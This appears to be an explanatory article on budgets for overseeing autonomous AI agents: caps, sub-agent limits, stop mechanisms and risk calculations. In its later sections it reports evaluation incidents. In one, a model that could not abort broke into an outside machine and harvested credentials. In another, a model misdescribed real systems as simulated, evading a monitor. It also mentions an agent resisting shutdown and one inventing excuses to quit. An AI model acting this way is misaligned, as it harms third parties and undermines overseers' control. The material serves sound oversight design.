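# Time budgets and action budgets for overseeing autonomous AI agents

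## What a budget on an autonomous agent is and what it is meant to do

An autonomous AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop. It reads files, runs commands, searches the web or sends messages, and receives each result before choosing its next action. People now leave these agents unsupervised for minutes, hours or sometimes days. A budget is the amount of time, actions, computation or money that an agent may use before it must stop or ask a person. It is one of the simplest controls because enforcing it requires only counting what the agent uses, without understanding what the agent is doing. A major limitation is that a budget restricts how many chances an agent has to do harm, but not how much harm it can do each time.

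### One run, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a software library. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model the bug report and a list of tools. The model replies with a request to search the code for a function name. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model then requests a file, and the harness adds its contents. The loop continues until the model reports that the bug is fixed or the harness ends it. Each pass through the loop, in which the model decides what to do next and usually calls a tool, is a step. The whole execution, from the developer's request to the end of the loop, is a run. Suppose this run takes 30 steps, 12 minutes and 400,000 tokens. Tokens are the small units of text, often pieces of words, that models read and write.

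Those figures are invented, but real runs are similar. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced a 31-step run in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a bug in the astronomy library Astropy. The model planned at step 1, wrote a script to reproduce the bug at step 10, ran tests at steps 23 and 28, and wrote up the fix at step 31. Across 500 bug reports of this kind, the same model used about 30% of its steps to search and read code and about 34% to edit and debug it. A step count therefore combines harmless searching and reading with actions that change something.

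One bug can use this many tokens because every call to the model includes the conversation so far, as *FlowPlan* (2026), a proposal for making coding agents cheaper, explains. If the conversation starts at 4,000 tokens and each step adds 640, the model processes about 22,600 tokens at step 30 and just under 400,000 over all 30 steps. Over 60 steps it would process about 1.4 million, more than three times as many for twice the steps.

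### Three different lengths

The developer might have needed an hour to fix this bug, while the agent ran for 12 minutes and took 30 steps. People often confuse these three measures, but a budget can cap only the agent's running time and its number of steps.

The best-known yardstick for agents is the time horizon, from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It measures the difficulty of the tasks that a model completes at a given rate, usually 50%, by how long those tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the time horizon is not the length of time that agents can act autonomously. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, in large part because they take fewer actions, often writing code in one go and needing to look up less. An overseer who gives an agent five unsupervised hours because its time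 horizon is five hours has probably allowed far more time than the task needs.

It is easy to confuse how long an agent runs with how long its task would take a person. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* has a passage headed "Agents work longer hours on harder tasks", but its opening figure is about human hours. In May 2026, more than 70% of users of Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work, gave it a task that would take a person over an hour. The underlying research paper, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), separately measures the human time of a task, the agent's runtime and the number of agents working at once. The number of agents matters to an overseer too, because three simultaneous runs of 12 minutes produce 36 minutes of agent work to oversee in 12 minutes. More than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at the same time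 at some point each week.

Run duration is the wall-clock time an agent works between human inputs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that runs in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had a median duration of around 45 seconds and a 99.9th-percentile duration of about 42 minutes. METR put the time horizon of a Claude model of that period at nearly five hours, but Anthropic warns against comparing the figures directly because in ordinary use Claude pauses to ask questions and people interrupt it.

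An overseer also cannot judge how much an agent has done from elapsed time. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places an order and waits three weeks for the goods. The agent spends nearly all of that time waiting and takes its steps in short bursts. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that spent ten days reproducing a published machine-learning result while a person attended once a day. Its supervising session woke 211 times, and the system went through 438 worker sessions. A one-month calendar cap would treat the two agents alike.

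Step counts have a difficulty of their own, which is that they depend on the model. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, recorded averages from 12 steps per task for Claude Opus 4.7 to 63 for Qwen3-235B. In the experiments of *AgentStop* (2026), a smaller Qwen model needed up to 50 or 60 calls and 8 to 10 minutes, though many runs ended by step 20 or 30. The invented cap of 30 steps would be roomy for one of these models and would cut another off halfway. (The vocabulary varies as well. Bai and colleagues call a step a "round" and Lin and colleagues a "turn", whereas in Anthropic's study a turn is the whole stretch from when Claude starts working to when it stops.)

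### Limits from outside and budgets the agent must reason about

Operating systems have always limited the memory and processor time a program can use, and they kill a program that exceeds its limits. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that these limits do not depend on what the program is meant to accomplish. An agent chooses its next action as it goes, so it can take the remaining allowance into account by simplifying its approach, accepting a rougher result or asking for more. Foster reserves the word "budget" for a constraint that the agent must reason about in this way.

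Product documentation uses "budget" more loosely, so two narrower terms are useful. A hard cap is a budget that the harness enforces regardless of what the agent does. A disclosed budget is one that the operator tells the agent about, and it can also be a hard cap.

Docker's *Budget*, a documentation page on running agents, describes a hard cap. The operator can set limits on money, tokens and working time (the sample file has fifty cents, 100,000 tokens and ten minutes). When a run crosses one, it stops with a message that names the limit. By default, runs have no limits.

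Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token budget that the model sees as a running countdown. In the worked example, a security audit starts with 100,000 tokens. About 95,000 remain after the model thinks and calls a tool, 88,200 after it reads the result and calls another tool, and 81,000 after the final report. The documentation calls the budget a "soft hint, not a hard cap", and the model may exceed it if stopping partway through an action would be more disruptive than finishing. The model may also decline a job, or shrink it, when the budget looks too small.

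Whether an overseer needs a hard cap or a disclosed budget depends on whether the concern is money or safety. A hard cap works even if the agent is confused or malicious text on a web page has turned it against its user, but it can interrupt an operation and leave a change half-finished. A disclosed budget lets the agent wrap up its work before stopping, but only if the agent cooperates. That may be enough for saving money. For safety, only the hard cap should count as a control, and disclosure is best treated as a way to make the stop less messy.

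### The agent's own computation and what its actions commit

Lin and colleagues distinguish internal budgets, which cover the agent's own computation, from external budgets, which cover what its actions commit in the world. This distinction is easy to miss when the budget is in dollars.

An internal budget caps a running total. If the agent generates c₁ fresh tokens at step 1, c₂ at step 2 and so on, its total after k steps is c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ, and a cap B requires the total for the whole run to stay at or below B. An external budget usually covers several resources, each with its own cap. In the warehouse simulation that Lin and colleagues built from company data, an agent makes 12 rounds of purchasing decisions over 24 simulated weeks, with limits on dollars, weeks and storage space. These limits interact. More stock can raise revenue but fills the warehouse, and borrowing provides cash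 now but has to be repaid later.

A budget of money or computation can limit either the resources used to run the agent or the resources the agent uses for its task. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a tutorial for Anthropic's hosted agents, sets a spending cap that counts the cost of model tokens at list price. The cap would not count an order the agent places with a supplier, however large. The research agent of Nijkamp and colleagues had a cap of 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and used 2,215. Those hours were for the experiments it launched and were separate from the tokens it used to plan them.

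An internal budget, such as a token limit, is a poor proxy for external cost. Foster gives the example of an agent that monitors a company's cloud servers, notices an anomaly and provisions more resources, and the cost becomes visible only after the money is spent. A command to rent a hundred machines takes hardly more tokens than a command to rent one.

### What an overseer can use a budget for

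The most general purpose of a budget is to cap exposure, meaning the number of steps an agent takes with nobody watching. An action is out of scope if it has an effect the operator has not allowed. If each step had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being out of scope, a 30-step run would contain 0.03 such actions on average, and a 300-step run would contain 0.3. The cap works even if the overseer does not know what form the mistake will take.

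A budget also stops runs that have gone astray. Avilla remarks that a coding agent can retry an unreliable test until morning, and measurements by Bai and colleagues suggest that agents are bad at giving up. They compared 230 tasks that all eight models solved with 100 that none solved. The models generally used more tokens on the unsolved tasks, from under half a million extra for GPT-5 to about two million for Kimi-K2, and the runs that used the most tokens tended to view and edit the same files repeatedly. Lin and colleagues ended runs once the model judged the task impossible, which cut 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A plain budget is cruder because it depends only on a run's length, so it will also end some slow runs that were about to succeed. Records should therefore list budget exhaustion, a run ending because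 the budget ran out, separately from failure.

Some overseers set a budget because they want the agent to pause. In Avilla's demonstration, an agent researching a software market has a cap of ten cents. It makes 11 tool calls and pauses at twelve cents, slightly over the cap because the platform checks the total only between requests. It has not started writing its report, but its files and conversation are intact. Avilla raises the cap to five dollars, and the agent continues from where it stopped and finishes at $1.83. A pause like this is a checkpoint, meaning a planned stop for human review, only if someone reads the work before raising the cap. If a script raises the cap automatically, the budget still controls cost, but nobody has reviewed the work.

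The remaining purpose of a budget is to limit what the agent can do. More computation can let a model finish work it would otherwise leave undone, which is why METR checks after its evaluations that the model had enough tokens. An overseer could therefore keep a run too short for the agent to finish a dangerous project. Judging by the figures from bug fixing, I would not rely heavily on this.

Bai and colleagues found that when a model attempted the same task four times, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then leveled off. Token use was also only loosely related to difficulty. Of the tasks that experts rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour, and 11.1% of the tasks rated at over an hour took fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. A token cap tight enough to block hard tasks would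 therefore block some easy ones and let some hard ones through.

### Why the size of a harm needs other controls

Suppose the coding agent deletes a production database at step 3 of 30. It is still within its budget, with 27 steps left. Expected harm is roughly the number of steps, times the chance that each step is harmful, times the damage a harmful step does. A budget sets the number of steps, so halving it halves the expected harm if the other two factors stay the same. The worst case is unchanged as long as the agent may take even one step with the power to delete the database. Few actions are irreversible in practice, though Anthropic notes that a single error can still have significant consequences.

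Permissions, isolated test environments and approval before dangerous actions limit the damage term. Budgets generally do not, though an external budget comes closest. A purchasing cap of $5,000 limits the money that one bad order can lose, provided the harness checks the price before the order goes out. Foster calls this anticipatory enforcement, and contrasts it with the usual practice of killing a process after it has exceeded its limit, when the irreversible action may already have happened.

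### The decisions an overseer has to make

Setting a budget, or judging someone else's, requires a few decisions, and each is easier once the earlier ones are made.

1. What to count (time, steps, tokens, money or some combination), and which part of the system enforces the limit.
2. How much risk to accept over a whole run, given some chance of an out-of-scope action at each step.
3. Whether to treat late steps as riskier than early ones, which is a question of evidence.
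4. How much the task needs, so that the budget does not end too many runs that would have succeeded.
5. Whether to tell the agent about the limit.
6. Where a person should review the work, and which actions need approval however much of the budget remains.
7. How to test the arrangement before relying on it, including whether the cap really stops a run that tries to continue.

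## Choosing what to count and enforcing the limit

Budgets are usually set in clock time, working time, steps, tokens or money. To limit exposure, an overseer should normally count steps or tool calls and add a clock-time limit in case something hangs. The other units suit narrower purposes. A limit in any of these units can allow far more activity than a reader would expect from the number.

### Clock time and working time

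Wall-clock time keeps running whether the model is generating text, a tool has hung or a server is down. It is therefore the only unit that guarantees a run ends by a particular time, and the one to use when the limit comes from somebody's schedule, such as a reviewer returning at two o'clock. It gives little idea of how much the agent does before the limit.

Suppose the model writes 600 tokens at each step and the tool then takes four seconds to respond. A step lasts 600/v + 4 seconds, where v is the model's speed in tokens per second. A 30-minute cap therefore allows 1,800/(600/v + 4) steps.

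| Model speed | Time per step | Steps in 30 minutes | Expected out-of-scope actions at 1 in 1,000 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens per second | 24 seconds | 75 | 0.075 |
| 100 tokens per second | 10 seconds | 180 | 0.18 |
| 300 tokens per second | 6 seconds | 300 | 0.30 |

The slowest model works at the pace of the invented bug-fixing run, and the middle one is close to the small Qwen model in the *AgentStop* experiments. An operator who replaces the slowest model with the fastest quadruples the exposure without changing the cap. Slow tools reduce it. If every step waits for a five-minute test suite, all three models complete only five steps in half an hour.

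The pace of very long runs varies as well. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, and two of them reached 1,881 and 2,074 actions. Those two runs therefore averaged somewhere between 28 and 104 actions per half hour.

*Setting Limits*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework Inspect, defines working time as clock time minus time spent waiting for things like a model connection, a retry, an approval or a person's answer. A limit on working time suits runs with long, harmless waits. For the purchasing agent that waits weeks for a delivery, a one-hour cap on working time would limit activity far better than a cap on calendar time. It would also keep a slow reviewer from using up the agent's allowance.

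The weakness of a working-time limit is that the harness measures only some of the work. Inspect does not count time used by background processes that continue during a wait, or by commands that an agent inside a sandbox (an isolated test environment) runs on its own. A run can therefore last much longer than its working limit, so UK AISI tells users to always set a clock limit too. Its example pairs 10 minutes of working time with 30 minutes on the clock.

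### Steps, and how much fits into one

A step cap limits how many decisions the model makes, whatever its speed, and can be used directly in an estimate of risk per step. The operator still has to decide what counts as a step. Inspect has a turn limit, which counts the model's responses, and a message limit, which counts every message in the conversation. If the conversation opens with two messages and the model makes one tool call per turn, a limit of 30 messages allows 14 turns and 14 calls. If it makes three calls per turn, the same limit allows 7 turns and 21 calls. Researchers have not agreed on a unit. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) found 17 units across 102 published evaluations.

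Failed tool calls should count against a safety budget. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026), a method for getting better answers from an agent on a fixed budget, counts only successful calls. That is reasonable when the aim is a good answer with limited resources. But if a safety budget ignored failed calls, an agent could try a forbidden action a hundred times, fail each time and still have its whole allowance left.

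A bigger problem is that one tool call can contain a program. A command that loops through 400 customer folders and deletes old files counts as one step and uses perhaps 40 tokens. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a research model that could not reach its assigned target and scanned roughly 9,000 others. At action 1,238, it recognized that it had broken into a real company and backed away. Even if every action up to then had been a scan, each would have covered about seven targets on average.

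The same thing happens in harmless work. In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, to speed up the training of a small language model. Kimi K3 wrote its own function for launching experiments and used it to run about ninety screening experiments.

Two measures help. One is to limit the time each command can run, as UK AISI does by allowing three minutes for a shell command within a 15-minute run. The other is to count effects where they leave the agent's environment. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a runtime that controls what agents may do, meters bytes read and written, processor time and the running time of any programs the agent starts. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes a stricter arrangement, in which the agents that GitHub runs on code repositories have read-only access and a separate system checks and caps all their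 proposed writes. A script that tries to open 500 issues then hits a limit on issues, even though running the script was only one step.

### Tokens and money

Token counts measure computation. They help control cost and catch an agent that keeps rereading the same files, but they are a poor measure of the actions an agent takes.

Total tokens also grow faster than steps. In the earlier example, where each step adds 640 tokens, a cap of 500,000 ends the run after 34 steps, and doubling the cap raises that to only 50. An agent that adds 200 tokens a step can take 53 steps under the original cap, so the cap allows more exposure when an agent reads and explains less. Inspect can avoid this by counting only the tokens the model writes. It can also apply a formula, such as a tenth of the input plus all of the output.

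Setting the limit in money puts different models on one scale, which helps when a run uses several. But how much an agent can do before it reaches the limit then depends on the model's price. UK AISI's sample price file lists one model at $2.00 per million input tokens and another at $0.10. Ignoring output and discounts for repeated input, a $2 cap allows 50 steps of the example run on the first model and 244 on the second.

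A spending cap also depends on someone having entered the prices. Inspect will not run with a cost limit if any model lacks a price, which is the safe way to fail. LangChain's LangSmith platform caps weekly spending on automated graders, but it enforces the cap only for supported models with configured prices, and LangChain tells customers to check this first. In *Concordat* (2026), a framework for structuring agent sessions, the application has to report dollar costs, and an early version kept running after the dollar budget had run out. For safety, a spending cap works better as a backstop than as the main limit.

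### Setting several caps at once

Since each unit misses something, overseers usually set several and stop the run when any one of them runs out. *Spend Less, Reason Better* writes the remaining budget at step t as a vector, b(t) = (tool calls left, tokens left), and subtracts the cost of each action:

b(t+1) = b(t) − C(action at t)

*Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) adds a limit on expected harm to its limits on tool calls and tokens. Harm there is a loss calculated from the agent's final answer, a baseline answer and the correct one, so it concerns spoiled answers and not damage in the world. The form carries over, though. For an overseer the vector would be

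B = (calls, tokens, time, ε)

where ε is the most risk the overseer will accept over the run. The harness can meter the first three. It cannot meter risk, so the operator has to convert ε into a number of calls beforehand. At one out-of-scope action per thousand calls, accepting an expected 0.05 such actions means a cap of 50 calls.

In this example, each agent has a budget of 50 calls, 800,000 tokens and 30 minutes, uses the slowest model and makes one call per step. The ordinary bug-fixing agent runs out of tokens after 44 steps. The terse agent has enough tokens for 72 steps, but the call limit stops it at 50. An agent that runs the five-minute test suite at every step runs out of time after five steps.

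Caps can differ by type of action. An agent might get 200 searches, five edits and one deployment. Similarly, GitHub by default allows a workflow to start one other workflow and assign one task to another agent. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run networks and cloud services, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) propose tying the execution budget to the agent's level of autonomy, along with its permitted tools, required checks and duties to undo changes.

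### What current tools set by default

Many operators will never change the default, so the choice of default matters. The table applies four defaults to the example run, in which each step takes 24 seconds and adds 640 tokens. Hercules is a commercial platform for building agents, agentmd is a small open-source framework, and METR's *Eval Set Config Reference* documents the software METR uses to run evaluations.

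| Tool | Default limit on a run | Steps in the example run |
|---|---|---|
| agentmd | 500,000 tokens | 34 |
| GitHub agentic workflows | 20 minutes | 50 |
| Hercules | 200 steps | 200 |
| METR evaluation runner | None | No limit |

The same job could end after 34 steps or never, depending on the tool. With the fastest of the three models, GitHub's 20-minute limit would also allow 200 steps, while the other figures would stay the same.

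GitHub's 20-minute default covers only the standard agent step. Other jobs in a workflow get 360 minutes, so a custom job that started its own agent could run for six hours. Hercules has optional limits on time and spending, and its run history records which limit stopped a run, so budget exhaustion is easy to distinguish from failure. METR's runner can limit messages, tokens, clock time, working time and cost, but each limit is off until someone sets it. GitHub advises starting with conservative limits and raising them as needed. This is sound advice for any of these tools, because a limit that is too tight shows up quickly in the records, while one that is too loose may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

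### Sub-agents and orphans

Many harnesses let an agent start other agents to do part of its work. If each new agent gets a fresh budget, the original cap does little to limit the total work. An agent with 50 steps that starts five sub-agents with 50 steps each can cause 300 steps of work. If each of those starts five more, the total is 1,550. The chance that at least one agent acts out of scope also rises with the number of agents.

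The harness has to subtract what sub-agents use from the parent's remaining budget, because giving each sub-agent a smaller allowance does not by itself limit the total. In *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, a sub-agent gets half its parent's time and iterations by default, and up to five can run at once. A parent with 50 iterations could start five sub-agents with 25 each, for 175 in total including its own, and then start more as those finished.

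*Concordat* splits the budget between a parent agent and its sub-agents. A parent with 50 tool calls that gives 20 to a sub-agent keeps 30, and it cannot give a sub-agent unlimited use of anything that is limited for itself. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent could give a sub-agent minus 20 calls and end up with 70. *Agent libOS* counts every action against the budgets of the agent that takes it and all its ancestors, so sub-agents draw on a shared pool. Both methods keep the total within the original cap. Splitting guarantees each sub-agent its share but can leave calls unused in one branch while another runs out. A shared pool avoids that waste, but one sub-agent can use up everything.

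A limit on a sub-agent can mislead because it may not cap the sub-agent's total use. When an agent calls a sub-agent as a tool in Inspect, the limit applies afresh to each call. If the sub-agent reaches it, the parent receives a message and the run continues. A sub-agent limited to 500,000 tokens could therefore use five million over ten calls. A token limit on the whole run prevents this, because tokens count towards every limit in force. A message limit on the whole run may not, because Inspect checks only the innermost message limit.

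Time needs to be budgeted differently from actions because agents working in parallel use the same minutes. Five sub-agents can do 150 minutes of work within a 30-minute cap. They should all inherit the parent's deadline and share a step limit that restricts how much they do before then.

A sub-agent whose parent has stopped is called an orphan, and it may keep working when nobody expects its results. People can also leave agents running by accident. In the *Prime Agent* system, a background service owns the sessions, so they continue after the user disconnects. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends shutting down all of an agent's descendants along with it, giving orphans a fixed lifespan, and capping the number of agents and their resources.

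To enforce a fixed lifespan, the harness gives each sub-agent an expiry time when the sub-agent starts. At that time, the harness ends the sub-agent and cancels its credentials. The timer must not depend on the parent, because the parent may have failed. *L3M* (2026), a harness for agents that extend themselves, removes a whole family of agents, starting with the deepest, and deletes their permissions so that nothing can run under their names again. A harness should also block new sub-agents once a shutdown begins, because a parent that is still running could otherwise replace the ones it loses.

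Two other timers are easy to mistake for a limit on how long an agent can run. GitHub's "stop-after" setting prevents a workflow from starting after a given date, but the check happens before the agent runs, so only the separate timeout ends a run in progress. In Claude Code, a sub-agent fails if it stalls partway through a response for 10 minutes, but an orphaned sub-agent that keeps working would never trigger that timer.

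### What should happen at the limit

A well-designed stop begins before the budget runs out. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), which studies models that direct other models as workers, reports usage to the directing model after every tenth of the budget. At nine tenths it sends an instruction to finish now. If the model has still not finished when the budget runs out, the system submits the latest worker's output, which may not be the best one. (Warnings may also change how an agent behaves along the way.)

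In a 50-step run, this schedule would leave the last five steps for wrapping up. Those five must count toward the 50, or the real cap is 55. During them, the harness can withdraw the tools that change anything outside the agent's workspace, while still letting the agent read, save and write.

The harness should save the files, the conversation and a list of running processes itself, because a confused agent may not. The agent can add a handover note listing what it finished, what it left half-done and what it would do next. Whoever picks up the work should check the note against the harness's log. In one of the cybersecurity incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described real systems as simulated. An automated monitor that Anthropic later ran over the transcript flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the transcript included the model's reasoning and about 50% when the reasoning was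 removed. A persuasive handover note could mislead a human reviewer in the same way.

To continue, the agent can request a larger budget and wait. Otherwise, the harness enforces a hard stop by refusing further steps, ending every process the agent started (including background processes), and canceling its credentials.

How far a run can overshoot its budget depends on when the harness checks it. agentmd checks after every message, so the message that crosses the limit has already used its tokens. *Agent libOS* reserves the most a call could use before sending it and corrects the figure afterwards. If the actual usage is unknown, it normally counts the maximum. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets, tested two systems that check in advance. Each refused all 30 test requests before any reached a model provider. Advance checks are worth the extra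 work when the budget limits money or external actions.

### Abrupt and graceful stops

The choice of unit also affects when the agent is stopped. Inspect checks its token limit when the agent next calls the model, which is between steps. Its clock limit cancels the work at the first opportunity, which can be in the middle of a step. If that step has converted 600 of a database's 1,000 tables, stopping it there could leave the application unable to read either the converted or the unconverted tables, so letting the step finish might be safer.

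Letting an agent end gracefully gives it more time to act. That is fine if the run is merely slow. But if a monitor or a person detects the agent doing harm, or the agent ignores the instruction to wrap up, the harness should kill it at once and leave people to repair any half-finished work. Operators can reduce the damage from a sudden kill by having agents work on copies and by grouping database changes so that either all of them take effect or none do.

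Restoring saved state undoes only changes that stayed inside the system. *L3M* can return an agent to an earlier point and restore the files it changed, but it cannot take back a web request or code the agent has sent elsewhere.

### Who may grant more

Extending a budget adds risk, so a person accountable for the consequences of the run should decide whether to allow it. The agent can request an extension, but neither it nor a script should be able to approve one. A parent agent may increase a sub-agent's budget only by drawing on what remains of its own.

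In *Concordat*, a model can request a human decision, but only an approval function supplied by the application can give one. An application could, however, supply a function that approves every request. GitHub lets operators name reviewers who must approve sensitive operations. Its optional limit on how often a user can start workflows is looser because, by default, it exempts everyone with write access or higher.

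Whoever decides whether to extend a budget should consider the risk of the whole run, so a 50-step run with three 50-step extensions should be judged as a 200-step run. The extension should also raise only the limit the agent reached. If an agent needs another 20 minutes because the test server is slow, the extension should add time but not calls.

### Keeping the counter and the stop out of reach

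A cap does not reliably constrain an agent that can edit it. In agentmd, settings in an agent's own definition file override the user's general defaults, so an agent that can write to that file could raise its limit for the next run, perhaps as part of what looks like a sensible configuration fix. Inspect keeps its controls outside the sandbox, so the agent's code cannot pause the working clock.

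The process that stops the run needs the same protection as the counter. Bouke's list of 22 incidents includes a 2025 test by the research group Palisade in which an agent resisted shutdown. Bouke attributes the resistance to permissions on a live or editable resource. The stopping process should therefore use an account the agent cannot access, run on a different machine if possible, and work without the agent's cooperation.

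### When the agent tries to stop

The agent should not be able to prevent a stop, but it should always be able to end its own run by declaring the task infeasible or handing it to a person. Such a safe stop can come long before the budget runs out, provided the harness carries it out.

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was trying to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a security exercise. It accidentally gave the target a network address that clashed with another machine's, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. According to Anthropic, the model recognized this and used a command to abort the task. The command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluation harness. The model tried to give up seven more times.

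Unable to leave, the agent first tried other permitted routes to the target. It then explored its surroundings and found an internet connection that should not have been there. It got into an outside party's machine, found a password in a file and used it to gain administrator access. After that it collected more credentials, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the token budget ran out.

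The cap worked as configured, but it could not replace a working abort command, which would have ended the run before the model touched anyone else's system. The model was partly at fault because it kept attacking and never questioned whether it had permission. Even so, Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three, largely because the model tried to stop.

Bouke does not count an attempt like this as a safe stop, because the harness did not act on it, and recommends that evaluators record such attempts separately. Otherwise the log shows that the agent used up its budget but not that it tried to stop. Of the 22 incident reports Bouke reviewed, this was the only one that recorded whether the agent had a way to stop.

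The harness should end the run at the agent's first valid request to stop, even though some agents will quit too easily. Anthropic looked at training episodes in which Mythos 5 had argued its way around a constraint, and in 18.6% of them the model had invented an excuse to quit. But a person can usually fix an unnecessary stop by reading the agent's reason and restarting the task. If the abort command itself fails, the harness should pause the run and alert someone, because an agent that cannot leave an impossible task may start looking for other ways to finish it.

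## Calculating how risk accumulates over an unsupervised run

To convert a risk tolerance into a step limit, an overseer needs to estimate the chance of trouble at each step and combine those chances over the run. The simplest method assumes that the chance is constant and that nothing else ends the run. A better method accounts for runs in which the agent finishes, gives up or is stopped before anything goes wrong, which makes a large difference for long budgets.

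### The same chance at every step

Take again an agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of acting out of scope at each step. It gets through one step safely with probability 0.999, two steps with probability 0.999², and so on. If p is the chance per step, the chance of at least one out-of-scope action in K steps is

1 − (1 − p)^K

The probability of at least one out-of-scope action is 2.96% for 30 steps and 25.9% for 300, a little less than K × p, the expected number of such actions. The gap grows with run length because longer runs are more likely to contain more than one out-of-scope action. K × p is a safe shortcut because it never underestimates the probability.

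Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, do the same calculation for ordinary mistakes. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has less than a 50% chance of getting 69 steps right in a row. They treat this only as a baseline, partly because an agent can recover from a mistake and still succeed. The formula suits out-of-scope actions better, since an email the agent has sent stays sent even if the run succeeds. But it leaves out that most runs end because the agent finishes, after which it can do no more harm.

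### Four ways for a run to end

Bouke handles this with a competing-hazards model. A hazard is the probability that something happens at a given step, if the run has lasted until then. At each step, the run can end in one of four ways, each with its own hazard:

- s: the agent completes the task within scope.
- g: the agent makes a safe stop.
- e: the agent takes an out-of-scope action.
- d: a monitor stops the run.

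The total hazard is h = s + g + e + d, and the run continues to the next step with probability 1 − h. The model ends the run at an out-of-scope action, even though a real agent may carry on, because the event the overseer wanted to prevent has already happened.

For the out-of-scope action to come at step t, the run must first get through t − 1 steps without ending, which has probability (1 − h)^(t−1). Adding up the chances for steps 1 to K gives the cumulative risk:

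F(K) = e + e(1 − h) + e(1 − h)² + … + e(1 − h)^(K−1) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

As the budget grows, (1 − h)^K shrinks towards zero and the risk approaches a ceiling of e/h, because every run eventually ends and only a fraction e/h of runs end badly. In the simpler formula, the risk approaches 1 instead.

Under a finite budget, the risk depends on how quickly runs end as well as on the ceiling. Bouke compares two agents that are each as likely to go out of scope as to finish, so both have a ceiling of 50%. The first has a 1% chance of each outcome per step, and its risk over 10 steps is 9.2%. The second has a 10% chance of each, and its risk is 44.6% because its runs end much sooner.

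To find the largest budget that keeps the risk at or below a tolerance ε, set F(K) equal to ε, solve for K and round down:

K_max = floor[ ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h) ]

If ε is at least e/h, even an unlimited run stays within the tolerance, so the formula has no solution and no cap is needed.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an agent with no monitor has e = 0.0005, s = 0.02 and g = 0.005. The total hazard is 0.0255 and the ceiling is 0.0005/0.0255, or 1.96%. For a tolerance of 1%, K_max is ln(0.49)/ln(0.9745) = 27.6, which rounds down to 27 steps.

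| Budget | Out-of-scope action | Task completed | Safe stop | Still running at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.45% | 18% | 4% | 77% |
| 27 steps | 0.98% | 39% | 10% | 50% |
| 50 steps | 1.42% | 57% | 14% | 27% |
| 100 steps | 1.81% | 73% | 18% | 8% |
| No limit | 1.96% | 78% | 20% | 0% |

The 27-step cap halves the risk, but it also halves the number of completed tasks. That is a poor trade-off if an out-of-scope action would take an hour to clean up, but a reasonable one if it could expose customer records.

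The trade-off gets worse if the operator restarts unfinished runs. With constant hazards, an agent starting again at step 1 is as likely to go out of scope at its next step as one continuing from step 28. If the operator keeps restarting until every task ends some way other than reaching the cap, the risk per task returns to 1.96%. The cap reduces risk only if a person takes over the unfinished work, or if someone reviews the run before it continues and catches what would have gone wrong.

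Halving e has a larger effect than doubling g. Halving e lowers the ceiling to 0.99%, so the overseer no longer needs a cap. Doubling g, so that the agent stops safely twice as often, raises K_max only from 27 to 30. It raises the share of runs that stop safely within 27 steps from about 10% to about 19%, which lowers the risk over those steps only from 0.98% to 0.93%.

An overseer who has estimated e but not s or g can use the simpler calculation and cap the run at ε/e steps, which is 20 here. The risk would then stay within 1% even if the agent never finished or stopped.

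Safe stopping matters far more when the task is impossible. Setting s to zero in the example raises the ceiling from 1.96% to 9.1%, because the agent either stops safely or eventually goes out of scope. If g is also zero and there is no monitor, the ceiling is 100%. A step cap is most valuable in this situation, and the overseer may not know beforehand which tasks are impossible.

### Which control changes which hazard

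Bouke splits the hazard of an out-of-scope action into two parts:

e = a × b

Here a is the probability that the agent attempts something out of scope at a given step, and b is the probability that the environment lets the attempt succeed. In the worked example, e could be 0.0005 because the agent makes such an attempt at one step in 200 and one attempt in ten succeeds. Because a blocked attempt does not end the run, the logs would show about nine blocked attempts for every successful one, and the blocked attempts could warn the overseer before any harm occurred.

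The developer mostly controls training and instructions, which mainly lower a and raise g. Whoever runs the environment mostly controls isolation, permissions and careful password handling, which lower b. Halving either a or b halves e, so an operator who cannot retrain the model can reduce e by the same amount by closing off half of the successful routes. A step cap changes only K, not the agent's inclination to overstep or how permissive the environment is.

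In practice, a and b are harder to separate. What an agent tries depends on what it finds, and a blocked agent may look for another route. If tighter permissions halve b but the agent makes twice as many attempts in response, e stays the same. Bouke therefore warns against treating a as a fixed property of the agent and b as a fixed property of the environment.

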